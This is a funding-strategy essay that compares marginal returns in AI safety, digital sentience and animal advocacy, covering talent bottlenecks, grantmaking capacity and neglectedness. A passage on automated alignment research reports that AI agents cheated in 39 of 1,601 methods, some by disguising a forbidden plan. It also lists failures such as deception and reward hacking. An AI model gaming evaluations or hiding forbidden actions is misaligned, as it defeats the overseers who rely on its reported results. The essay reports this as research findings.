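Rethink Priorities coordinated the exercise and took part in it. Its staff checked that the groups used the same method but did not vet their figures. The total could also be too low, because two groups declined to take part and the survey left out organisations that do not exist yet.

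Wild Animal Initiative receives most of the five groups' combined funding and reported the most room for more funding. Its target budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, and it listed another $3.1 million of more ambitious work, including faster progress on contraception for rodents. Rodent contraception could spare many animals a short and painful life, but its connection to the far future is indirect. A longtermist donor might prefer to fund building an academic field, because trained researchers and established journals could last for decades.

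Animal Ethics is closer to her aims because it works on invertebrates and future risks to animals as well as on wild animals today. Its 2026 funding request includes a campaign to present fish and other aquatic animals as individuals with interests, which is intended to expand the moral circle. The money would pay for a documentary in English and Chinese, technical reports on sentience, and talks for teachers, universities and advocacy groups, with India among the target countries. In one of its funding scenarios, Animal Ethics would also spend part of the donations and some of its reserves on finding new donors. This is sensible for a small charity, but it means the donor's last $50,000 might go to fundraising.

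Katz and colleagues also asked whether wild animal welfare should have its own fund. A dedicated fund would give large donors an obvious place to give and protect the field if general animal funds changed their priorities. But it would need staff, who are scarce, and other grantmakers might cut their support if they thought the new fund had met the need. In that case, a million dollars given through the fund would add less than a million to the field.

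### How AI systems treat animals

A few projects try to influence how AI systems reason about animals. Mycelium, a small team seeking funding on Manifund, has built a test called MANTA. A tester argues with a model over several exchanges and measures whether its reasoning about animal welfare changes under pressure. The project began in early 2026, and SPAR paid for its computing. Mycelium says Google DeepMind uses the test internally.

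If this account is right, a very small project reached one of the few companies that decide how leading models behave, and it would be hard to match that with a public campaign of the same cost. But a company can run a test without changing its models, and a model that defends animals in conversation may still ignore them when it plans a supply chain. The donor could ask Mycelium whether DeepMind has changed anything because of the results. She could also pay for a test of what models do, such as having AI agents order food for a conference and recording how they weigh animal welfare against price.

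Longview includes this subject in its call for proposals because it thinks today's development methods may shape future AI systems. Policy work is another opportunity. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act lists risks to non-human welfare among those for developers of general-purpose models to consider. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* notes that people from Sentient Futures and Anima International, an animal charity, had recommended this during consultations. Their advice may not have been decisive, and developers can consider a risk without acting on it. Still, responding to a consultation costs very little, and European AI rules could affect products sold worldwide.

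### Doubts about tractability

The most basic doubt about digital sentience work is that no one can check whether it helps, because researchers have no reliable indicator of consciousness in an AI system. An animal charity can count the hens that have left cages, and few people doubt that hens can suffer. If a company lets its model end abusive conversations, nobody knows whether this prevents any suffering. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness belongs to living things and that a conscious computer is unlikely, in which case the feature would probably do nothing for the model.

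Some of the field's work would be useful even if Seth is right. Better evidence would help people who might otherwise make large sacrifices for a chatbot they wrongly believe suffers. Institutions can also prepare for lasting disagreement. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that continuing public deliberation could produce agreement on how to treat AI systems even among people who disagree about whether those systems are conscious. Research on governance and public understanding is therefore a safer choice for the donor than a project that is useful only if today's models have feelings.

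The critic in the 2024 debate thought the supporters had described an enormous possible problem without saying what anyone could do about it. He compared their reasoning with the fear in 2008 that CERN's particle collider might create a black hole. Another participant was surprised that nobody had tried even a rough estimate of the suffering prevented per dollar, which would have allowed a comparison with work on factory farming. Another option was to leave AI welfare to a later, better-informed generation.

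Supporters replied that if a few groups had campaigned against intensive animal agriculture in the 1930s, they might have got some of its worst practices banned before farmers came to depend on them. One person added that AI could be easier to influence because people are designing the systems from scratch. The comparison with farming favours early action only where campaigners have something specific to ask for. They have more to ask for now than in 2024, since Anthropic has introduced welfare assessments and interviews its models before retiring them. But most of these measures come from one company whose leaders were already sympathetic, so they are weak evidence of what a grant could achieve elsewhere.

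Advocates could also provoke opposition that outlasts their campaign. Early in 2026 a coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded that no AI system become a legal person, and the historian Yuval Harari called for a worldwide ban. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warned that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. Longview also says that overzealous sympathy for AI models could block measures to reduce risk. A badly judged campaign for AI rights could therefore have negative marginal value, harming AI safety as well as digital sentience.

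Longview prefers research to advocacy and looks for applicants who understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk from AI. Newspapers and politicians have already taken up the debate about digital minds, so staying silent would not prevent it. This is a good reason to fund public opinion research and a list of experts whom journalists can call, but a much weaker reason for a large advertising budget.

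Wild animals are so numerous that it is hard to find measures that help them and to deliver those measures widely. One reader of Katz and colleagues' post wanted to see a few clear practical successes, however small, since most groups in the field concentrate on research. Such a success would also help longtermist donors by showing whether people who accept one measure for wild animals become more willing to accept the next.

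### How much the two fields could use in a year

The same reader, drawing on experience in global health, thought few organisations could sensibly do more than double or triple their spending in a year. Digital sentience funding is $2 million to $5 million, so by this rule it could grow to between $4 million and $15 million. Meeting the known needs would put the total near the middle of that range. The projects left over from the Consortium's 2025 round would have taken $2.5 million, a third of Rethink Priorities' request is about $0.7 million, and three more scientists at Eleos might cost $1 million. Together they would have raised the field's total to between $6 million and $9 million.

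A reasonable estimate is that digital sentience work could use $5 million to $15 million well in a year, or $3 million to $10 million more than it received in 2025. The upper end would require several new organisations with capable founders. Longview's 2026 grants will have met part of this need, so the donor should ask Longview which good applications it could not afford to fund.

The estimate for longtermist animal advocacy has to start from the $3.2 million to $8.2 million that the five wild animal groups could use. If a quarter to a half of that work serves the far future, the longtermist share is roughly $1 million to $4 million. Projects on how AI systems treat animals might use another $0.5 million to $2 million, though this is a guess based on a handful of small teams. In total, the field could spend about $1 million to $6 million more in a year.

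Together the two fields have room for perhaps $4 million to $16 million a year beyond their recent funding. The higher figure is a tenth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Either field has room for the donor's $1 million, but a foundation that wanted to give the two fields $50 million would have to spread it over several years.

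## When people, not money, are the limit

A foundation can commit $50 million in an afternoon, but a field may need years to find and train the people who would spend it well. The returns curve used so far has funding as its only input, so it can't show what happens when money grows faster than the workforce. A formula with two inputs can:

Y = M^a · L^(1−a)

Y is the useful work a field does in a year, M is the money it spends and L is the number of skilled people in it. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the work depends on money. Doubling both inputs doubles the work, while doubling only one of them achieves less. The next dollar and the next person add

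dollar: a · (L/M)^(1−a)  person: (1−a) · (M/L)^a

Economists call these amounts marginal products. Suppose a field's money grows sixfold and its workforce grows by half, so there is four times as much money per person. If a is 0.5, the next dollar adds half as much work as before and the next person adds twice as much.

| a | Next dollar, compared with before | Next person, compared with before |
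|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 141% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 200% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 283% |

A person becomes four times as valuable relative to a dollar, whatever the value of a. But the table measures work, and a field's later work may do less good than its earlier work. If total good rises only with the logarithm of Y, then at a = 0.5 the next dollar is worth 17 per cent of its earlier value, and the next person 67 per cent.

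The formula also assumes that money can partly replace people, which is sometimes false. If a field has 1,000 researchers and each needs $300,000 a year, it can use $300 million, and an extra dollar adds nothing. One more researcher would let it use another $300,000. Most fields probably fall between the formula's assumption and this extreme, because money can raise salaries, train newcomers and buy computing time, but none of these quickly produces experienced researchers.

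### Why a donor and a job-seeker may choose differently

Imagine a large field with $900 million and 900 people, and a small one with $4 million and 64 people. Let a be 0.5 in both, and let a unit of work in the large field do twice as much good as a unit in the small one. A donor who gives $1 million then adds about 1 unit of good in the large field or 1.9 in the small one, so she should give to the small field. A job-seeker adds 1 unit in the large field or about 0.13 in the small one, so he should join the large field.

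The large field has $1 million for each person and the small one has $62,500, so the large field is shorter of people and the small one is shorter of money. With these budgets, the donor and the job-seeker would choose different fields whenever a unit of work in the large field was worth between roughly a quarter and four times as much as a unit in the small one. A real job-seeker would also need a vacancy and the right skills for it, which could easily matter more than a difference of this size.

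### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from about 300 to 600, while the number of people in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. A curve fitted to the technical data implies growth of 21 per cent a year, or about half over two years. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are set to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so the example in which money grows sixfold and the workforce grows by half may be close to what happened. But many of those commitments cover several years. If actual spending only tripled, then at a = 0.5 the next dollar would add 71 per cent as much work as before, instead of 50 per cent.

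The headcounts are rough. The analyst searched for organisations and estimated their staff from their websites, which misses people who do safety research in places that don't call it AI safety. A reader who works on technical safety at a university thought this left out a large part of the field. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on risks from very advanced AI. The list also includes Apart Research twice. It gives each organisation a single headcount, so a growth curve based on it would miss any hiring after an organisation's first year.

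Training programmes also provide evidence about the supply of people. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its summer 2025 programme, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Another 58 people had applied to be mentors. A year later it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS's *Summer 2026*), so the number of mentors grew by three-quarters and the number of fellows by less than a quarter. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has put the programme's admission rate at 4 to 7 per cent, which would mean between 1,700 and 3,000 applicants for 120 places.

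AI safety therefore has enough people who want to work in it, but employers lack people who can already lead a project or supervise others. A programme of ten or twelve weeks can't produce them, so employers can turn away thousands of applicants and still have posts they can't fill. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained that a team can hire only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers.

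### Grantmakers and founders

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. It expects each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Yet it routinely hires fewer people than planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious grantmaking in AI safety. Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta, who write about AI safety funding, have popularised this estimate, but Hazell spent about 20 minutes on it and had low confidence in it. He got 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders and advisers. If funders give $1.5 billion in 2026, each of the 30 to 60 would be responsible for $25 million to $50 million, which fits Coefficient Giving's figure for a new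 hire. A large sum per grantmaker does not by itself prove a shortage, because a grantmaker can renew a $70 million grant to a laboratory she knows well in less time than she would need to assess twenty unknown applicants.

One reader of the hiring post asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't ease its staff shortage by copying the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund hires temporary grantmakers, some without long experience in AI safety, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The grantmaker replied that new staff at Coefficient Giving would spend much of their time working out which organisations the field lacked and recruiting founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications. He had also hired several people straight from university who did well, though another reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient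 Giving might fill more posts if it recruited more widely, but it would then need to spend more time on training and supervision.

Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, also thought a lack of technical grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding, so more people to read applications would have helped only a little. The field would have gained more from people who could turn a vague idea into an organisation.

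A new grantmaker adds only part of the good that her $30 million does, because if Coefficient Giving fails to fill the post, it usually keeps the money for another year. Her contribution is what the field gains from having the money sooner and from her choosing better projects than someone else would have. That could still be worth many times her salary. If spending the $30 million one year earlier makes it even 5 per cent more valuable, the gain equals $1.5 million in grants.

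80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports the same lack of staff at other major funders and calls for dozens of new grantmakers. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes a course on the basics of grantmaking that she is helping to prepare at BlueDot Impact. A course could widen the pool of candidates fairly cheaply, but employers would still need to decide whom to trust with tens of millions of dollars.

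Founders are scarce too. EA Funds argues that AI safety has many programmes for finding and developing researchers but far fewer for starting the organisations that would employ them. It hopes its new Transformative AI Fund will persuade more people to start one. Someone with a secure job may not want to spend months looking for money before she can test her idea, and a first grant of $25,000 can make the difference between testing it and not.

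Coefficient Giving has its own scheme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund people who could start ambitious safety organisations. It thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good this way. L depends heavily on where a founder comes from, because someone who leaves a product team at an AI company adds a skilled person to the field, while someone who leaves a safety laboratory creates a vacancy there.

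### What digital sentience work is short of

Perhaps fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital sentience, but many more are interested. About 150 attended Eleos's conference in Berkeley in November 2025. Earlier that year, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Eleos brought together about 30 of the field's main thinkers for a workshop. Cambridge's course on digital minds received more than 3,000 applications and admitted fewer than 100 people, an even lower share than MATS admits.

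Applying for an introductory course takes little effort, and most of those 3,000 people probably had no plans to change careers. But if just 1 per cent of them became good full-time researchers, the field would gain 30 people, an increase of more than half.

Training them would take much of the existing researchers' time. Each of the 15 places on the Digital Minds Fellowship comes with a mentor, and Eleos staff already supervise several fellows in other programmes. If half of the 50 people working on digital sentience each took on one trainee a year, the field could train 25 people annually. Relative to its size, it could then grow more than twice as fast as technical AI safety has. Sentient Futures has set up a project incubator with more than 120 mentors and mentees, but only some of its 50 projects concern AI consciousness or welfare (Digital Minds Newsletter).

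The next difficulty is what trainees do afterwards. In announcing the fellowship, Cambridge Digital Minds (2026) acknowledged that career paths were less clear and promising research questions harder to identify than in AI safety. Employing 25 more people at $100,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year. The approved projects left unfunded in 2025 needed about as much, so the field then lacked the money to pay at least some people it could have used.

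Digital sentience work can also draw on experienced people from other disciplines. Longview's research fellowships are for scholars who already have the highest degree in a relevant subject, so a grant can bring in a trained philosopher or neuroscientist without years of preparation. *Digital minds governance* (2026) is based on interviews with 29 experts, held between February and April, about how society should act while nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious. It concludes that this area "barely exists as a field", but some of the 29 might do more of this work if a grant paid for part of their time.

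The evidence suggests that the field of digital sentience lacks secure jobs and mentoring time more than it lacks talented people who want to join. Most of this evidence consists of application numbers and funders' impressions, so before giving, a donor should also ask Eleos and New York University how many good candidates they turned away last year because they couldn't afford to hire them. If the answer is several, funding for salaries is the limit. If both had money but couldn't find anyone suitable, another grant for salaries would achieve little.

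### Higher pay, training and seed grants

Higher pay can ease a shortage of people, but each extra person often costs the field more than their salary. Suppose 1,000 researchers earn $200,000 each, and a 20 per cent pay rise for everyone attracts another 100. The total wage bill rises from $200 million to $264 million, so each newcomer costs the field $640,000 but earns only $240,000. If the rise mostly moves people from one safety organisation to another, the cost per newcomer is even higher.

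Higher pay in AI safety could also make hiring harder in the smaller field of digital sentience. Eleos, Redwood Research and Resolution all need people who can run experiments on language models. When Coefficient Giving encourages its safety grantees to pay more to compete for talent, Eleos may have to raise its own salaries or lose candidates. An additional dollar for digital sentience would then buy less work, even without a budget cut. Philosophers and social scientists get fewer offers from safety laboratories, so their salaries should rise less.

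Training costs less per person added. MATS gives each winter fellow a $19,200 stipend and computing time worth $24,000, so a million dollars would cover these costs for about 23 fellows. Three-quarters of those who took part before 2026 now work in the field. At the same rate, about 17 of the 23 would do so. If half of those would have entered the field anyway, the million adds eight or nine people. The cost of housing, meals, travel and staff would reduce this number, and other donors or companies must then pay the new researchers' salaries.

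MATS (2026) has moved to three programmes a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations. If each programme took 100 fellows and three-quarters of them stayed in the field, MATS would supply 225 people a year, about a fifth of the 2025 workforce. That alone would be close to the estimated growth rate for technical safety researchers. A donor deciding whether MATS could use more money should therefore look at where its former fellows go. If many are still looking for work six months later, more employers would help the field more than a fourth programme would.

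A million dollars would pay for 40 seed grants of $25,000. If 38 of them led nowhere and two produced organisations with ten staff each, the donor would have helped to create 20 jobs for $50,000 each, although other funders would have to keep paying for them. EA Funds expects most early grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve a great deal. Nobody knows how often a seed grant succeeds, so a donor should treat two successes in 40 as a target to check against the fund's record.

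### Computing power in place of people

MATS now spends more on a fellow's computing time than on the stipend. That spending makes a researcher more productive, but AI systems may also let funders fund research that needs fewer researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve the behaviour of other models. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

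The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request
- prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, or claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
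- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could see one another's results and build on them, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

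The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to develop ideas for seven of the failures, for up to eight hours each. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of just over six hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

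The comparison favours the agents because they could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the human researchers had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may be luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the comparison as direct. They propose a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

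Even so, five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The agents' cost excludes the processors that train the models. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results, which suggests that this kind of work needs little expert direction once the tests exist.

Suppose that a is 0.5 in the two-input formula and that AI systems can do a year of one person's work for $1 million. Once a field has more than $1 million per person, it can spend the excess on AI labour as well as equipment and other supplies, and the value of a donor's next dollar stops falling. A field with $4 million per person would then get as much from its next dollar as one with $1 million per person, whereas without AI labour it would get half as much.

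This works only for tasks that AI systems can do and people can check. Some alignment research has no test like the ones in the experiment. A researcher might have to judge whether an argument that a model is safe covers every important case, and a mistake may look convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, warns that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. One of the colleagues, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution, which will face the same risk when it uses AI in alignment theory.

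Agents may also cheat. In the experiment, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. In another study, summarised in Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If every month of automated research takes an expert a week to check, experts become the limit again, though at a higher level of output.

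Digital sentience work would probably gain less than safety work from automated researchers for now. An agent could run hundreds of tests of a model's self-reports, because a researcher can define success in advance. But it can't improve a model's welfare by trial and error when no test shows whether the model has any. Safety organisations can therefore turn large sums into useful work more easily than you would expect from their headcounts, at least on failures they can measure. Most of the money for digital sentience will still have to go towards paying people.

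## Whether neglected causes offer more impact per dollar

A donor might move a million dollars from AI safety to digital sentience because digital sentience is the smaller field. Diminishing returns alone don't justify this choice. They mean that the next dollar for AI safety does less good than earlier safety dollars did. The donor is also assuming that less-funded fields offer more good per extra dollar than better-funded ones, which can be false even when returns diminish in every field.

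### Two curves that both fall

The table shows how returns might fall in two invented programmes, one to prevent road deaths and one to prevent deaths from lightning.

| Programme's yearly funding | Roads: lives saved by the next million | Lightning: lives saved by the next million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 300 | 3 |
| $10 million | 100 | 1 |
| $100 million | 30 | 0.3 |
| $1,000 million | 10 | 0.1 |

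Returns fall equally fast in both programmes. If the road programme has $1,000 million and the lightning programme has $1 million, the next million saves 10 lives on the roads but only 3 from lightning. The lightning programme is a thousand times as neglected, but at equal funding an extra million would save a hundredth as many lives there, because lightning kills far fewer people. If road funding then grew a hundredfold, its next million would save only about one life, and the donor should switch to lightning.

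How well neglect predicts impact per dollar across many causes depends on how other donors chose where to give. Suppose returns are logarithmic and a field with ten times another's funding has, on average, r times its k (importance and tractability combined). The next dollar then does r/10 as much good in the better-funded field as in the other.

If donors picked causes by lottery, r would be about 1, and the next dollar would do ten times as much good in the smaller field. If all donors shared her values and knew what she knows, they would keep moving money until r reached 10, and she could not use a field's small budget as evidence that the next dollar would do more good there. r can also exceed 10. If one problem has 100 times the k of another but only 10 times the funding, the next dollar does more good in the first, even though it is more crowded.

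Some causes receive no money because even their best project falls below every funder's bar, and funders are right to leave many of these causes unfunded, however neglected they are.

### Set-up costs and missing expertise

While researching new ways to help animals, Šimčikas found problems that seemingly nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes (*A cause can be too neglected*, 2020). He first counted this in their favour, but then noticed that a newcomer would have to build up the knowledge from scratch, run an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and win support for a problem most people had never heard of. A donor to suicide hotlines has few of these difficulties, because existing organisations can use the money and train others. She can still look for unusually good value, for example by funding hotlines in countries with low costs.

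Suppose a new field needs $3 million of preparation that does no good by itself, and then does 10 units of good per million. An established field does 6. The new field comes out ahead only if funders put more than $7.5 million into it altogether:

10 × (7.5 − 3) = 6 × 7.5 = 45

If other people have already paid for the preparation, however, the donor's next million does 10 units of good at once.

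In digital sentience, earlier donors have already paid part of this cost, so a new donor can fund another researcher at Eleos or a place on the Cambridge fellowship without founding anything. Work on wild animals may be further behind. In *saulius's Quick takes*, Šimčikas finds ideas for helping wild animals harder to research than ideas for helping farmed animals, whose advocates already know useful intermediate goals such as welfare reforms. He thinks the field is too neglected for anyone to have a huge effect straight away.

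Starting an organisation to do an unfamiliar kind of work has set-up costs in AI safety too. These costs give the donor a reason to prefer a capable existing team to a new one in either field, but only a weak reason to prefer the larger field. Šimčikas called his point a minor argument, which the value of learning about a new cause can outweigh.

### Benefits that arrive all at once

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise a method they call myopic marginalism. An evaluator who uses it works out how much good a charity's recent spending did, then assumes that the next dollar will do about as much. This works for bednets, where each net protects roughly as many people as the one before, but it fails when benefits appear only once spending reaches certain thresholds. In their example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened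 magma that takes two people to lift. One worker alone achieves nothing, so a farmer who assumed that a second would add just as little would never hire anyone.

Harmful customs can work the same way, because each person follows the custom only while others do. Côté and Steuwer illustrate this with a game for two players:

- If both refuse to follow the custom, each gets 4.
- If both follow it, each gets −1.
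- If only one refuses, the refuser gets −3 and the other player gets −4.

If p is the chance that the other player refuses, refusing is worth 7p − 3 on average and following is worth −3p − 1, so refusing is better once p exceeds 20 per cent. If people in a large population meet at random, a campaign that persuades 15 per cent of them leaves everyone worse off and the custom survives, while one that persuades 21 per cent ends it. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped.

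Campaigns for animals could have thresholds of this kind. A restaurant that drops meat while its competitors keep it may lose customers, but once most restaurants have dropped it, one that still serves it may seem odd. An evaluator who measured only the first few years of such a campaign might find no benefit and wrongly conclude that more money would achieve nothing.

Thresholds can also make a large field more attractive. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the method 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes, describes "clustered value problems", which yield almost nothing until somebody completes the last step. AI alignment is one of its examples, on the assumption that even a small error in a system's goals would be disastrous. In that case, the billionth dollar towards a complete solution contributes as much as the first, because both are necessary. But much safety work has more gradual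 benefits. For example, better security makes an AI company somewhat safer even if nobody ever solves alignment.

A donor who doesn't know where the threshold lies can still estimate the average effect of her gift. Suppose a campaign succeeds once total spending passes an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100 million. If other people will spend $20 million, her $1 million raises the chance of success from 20 to 21 per cent. It would add the same percentage point if they spent $80 million. In this case the chance of success rises at a constant rate with total spending, so her gift does as much on average for a campaign with a small budget as for one with a large budget.

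But if she knows that success will cost at least $50 million, her gift to the $20 million campaign achieves nothing unless other donors follow. Côté and Steuwer doubt that anyone can estimate such thresholds reliably, since there are few past cases and local conditions differ. China was the only country where people practised footbinding, so its reformers had no earlier example to learn from.

A donor could respond by sticking to charities with measurable results. Côté and Steuwer accept this as a reasonable preference for safety but deny that it shows other charities are worse, because the measurements would miss those charities' benefits. It also helps little in choosing between AI safety and digital sentience, since neither offers the kind of proof that a bednet charity can.

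### When neglect is a warning

A cause may have little money because well-informed people examined it and turned it down. Suppose half the unfamiliar causes a donor comes across deserve funding. A careful funder who investigates them backs 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If that funder has looked at a cause and declined it, the chance that it is good falls from 50 to 20 per cent:

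(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The chance stays at 50 per cent if the funder has never looked at the cause, or if it refused for a reason unconnected with the cause's merits, such as a rule against working abroad. The donor therefore needs to know who has considered the cause and why they decided not to fund it.

Good Ventures' 2024 refusal to fund work on digital minds is a fairly mild warning by this standard, because the staff who advised it wanted to explore the area and Moskovitz, who provided the money, objected partly to the demands on his time. The size of AI safety funding also doesn't prove that many people independently judged it worthwhile, since one organisation, Coefficient Giving, supplied 72 per cent of the 2025 money on Manifund's list.

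### Why digital sentience has so little money

Digital sentience is neglected partly because it is new. Until a few years ago, few people had talked to a machine that could discuss its own feelings, so few had reason to wonder whether machines have feelings. A new field probably still has good projects that nobody has funded. But this neglect may not last, and if other funders are about to arrive, an early gift mainly means that projects they would have funded anyway start sooner.

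Moral circle work also sounds strange. People who find it absurd won't read the grant applications, so their failure to fund the work isn't evidence of its quality either way. Neglect is therefore a good sign for research that needs no public approval, but a worse one for a campaign to change the law, because the campaigners would have to persuade the same people who find the subject absurd.

Some people may oppose moral circle work out of self-interest. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, suggests that people might deny AI systems welfare rights even if they should have them. Such opposition could keep the field short of money for decades, but it would also make each dollar less effective.

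Other funders stay away because they doubt that anyone can make progress without a reliable indicator of consciousness. If they are right, the next dollar does less good and the neglect is justified.

Reputation also matters. Moskovitz worried that work on digital minds would make AI safety look like a concern about conscious robots. A private donor has less of a public image to protect, so a project that a prominent funder avoids for reputational reasons may offer her more impact per dollar. But if the work does confuse the public about AI risk, it does so no matter who pays for it, and she should subtract that harm from the project's expected benefit.

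Even if digital sentience is neglected partly for bad reasons, the next dollar could still do more good in AI safety. Suppose AI safety receives 200 times as much money as digital sentience but is 1,000 times as promising in importance and tractability combined. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do five times as much good in AI safety.

### Neglected work inside well-funded fields

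A donor can often find neglected work within a crowded field. *Against neglectedness* notes that only 4 of the 76 British animal charities on one list seem to focus on factory farming, although most people in effective altruism would consider it by far the most important current problem of those these charities address. A donor who saw only the total for animal charities would think the field was well supplied.

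These gaps exist because donors and organisations do not always take the best opportunities first. When they choose poorly, a newcomer with better judgment can do well in a field of any size, such as by directing others towards more valuable work. *Against neglectedness* suggests that the founders of GiveWell and Giving What We Can started from roughly that position. A donor should expect fewer such gaps in AI safety than among pet charities if other AI safety funders choose as carefully as she does.

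AI safety still seems to have some neglected problems. In August 2025 Forethought wrote that many people worry about dictatorship but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI. A coup may fail because some soldiers refuse to obey, but a general who commands autonomous weapons might need hardly anyone's consent. Forethought also wants more work on which values to give AI systems once developers know how to do so. Ideally, those values would still lead to a fairly good future if people lost control of such a system.

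Groups that Coefficient Giving leaves to other donors, such as right-of-centre policy organisations, are also neglected. The largest 2026 grants with published descriptions went to alignment, AI control and the study of AI progress, so the gap in work on coups may remain despite the new money. The public records leave out too many grants for an outsider to be sure.

A narrow category can make almost any work look neglected. Suppose $5 million goes to work labelled as preventing AI-enabled coups, within an AI safety field of $1,000 million. Security teams who stop thieves from copying a powerful model also make a coup harder. If just 2 per cent of the other safety money helps in this way, it adds about $20 million, bringing the total for the problem to about $25 million. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth a fifth of what it would be worth if the total were only $5 million.

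The donor should also divide the smaller field in the same way. Digital sentience includes tests of models' self-reports, research on law and public opinion, and the philosophy of consciousness, and one of these may have no full-time staff. If the donor compared the most neglected part of one field with the whole of the other, the choice of categories would determine the answer.

### Estimating the value of a grant directly

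Some critics would drop neglectedness and estimate the good done by the next dollar directly. *Against neglectedness* points out that when 80,000 Hours multiplies its three factors, the middle terms cancel, which leaves only good done per extra dollar. If someone can say what share of a problem a 1 per cent rise in funding would solve, and how much good that would do, they have nearly worked out the good done per extra dollar. The formula also fails for a problem with no funding, because any gift is then an infinite percentage increase.

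The essay objects most to people using budgets to end a discussion. Its author had repeatedly heard people dismiss climate change as "not very neglected" without looking at any particular project. In the comments, someone who had worked on the 80,000 Hours framework replied that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change but do not reverse their order. The organisation's overall view already put them closer together than simply applying the three factors would.

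Direct estimates work well when the chain of steps from spending to results is short and someone has measured most of the steps. For wastewater monitoring, a donor could estimate infections prevented per dollar from the cost per city and the days of earlier warning, but she would still have to guess how likely a severe pandemic is.

An estimate for digital sentience needs more guesses. She would have to put numbers on these questions, among others:

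- How likely is it that future AI systems will have experiences?
- How many of them will exist?
- How badly will people treat them by default?
- How likely is the research to change that treatment?
- How long will the change last?

If each of the five answers could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243 (3⁵) in either direction. The ratio of safety funding to digital sentience funding in 2025 was between 70 and 280, only a fourfold range. The budgets leave out a lot, but she knows them far more precisely than the answers to these questions.

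Uncertainty also makes the highest estimate likely to be too high, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects each do 5 units of good, but each estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 8. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 8, and a donor who chooses that project will expect 3 units too many. Šimčikas is less enthusiastic about projects for wild animals partly because the greater uncertainty makes this effect stronger.

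The two methods can work together. A donor considering fifty causes can use their budgets to choose five to examine closely, as long as she makes exceptions for crowded causes of great importance. When she compares two proposals, what each would do with the money should count for much more than the size of its field. A careful estimate of a project's effect already accounts for what others are doing, so if she includes neglectedness again, she risks counting the same advantage twice.

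### Where the rule helps

People tend to take cheap, obvious opportunities first, so a field with a long history of funding has probably used up more of them. This is the main reason to expect more impact per dollar from neglected causes. *Against neglectedness* adds that workers sometimes need years of groundwork to find out which opportunities are cheap. A field's next dollar can therefore do more good after that groundwork than before it.

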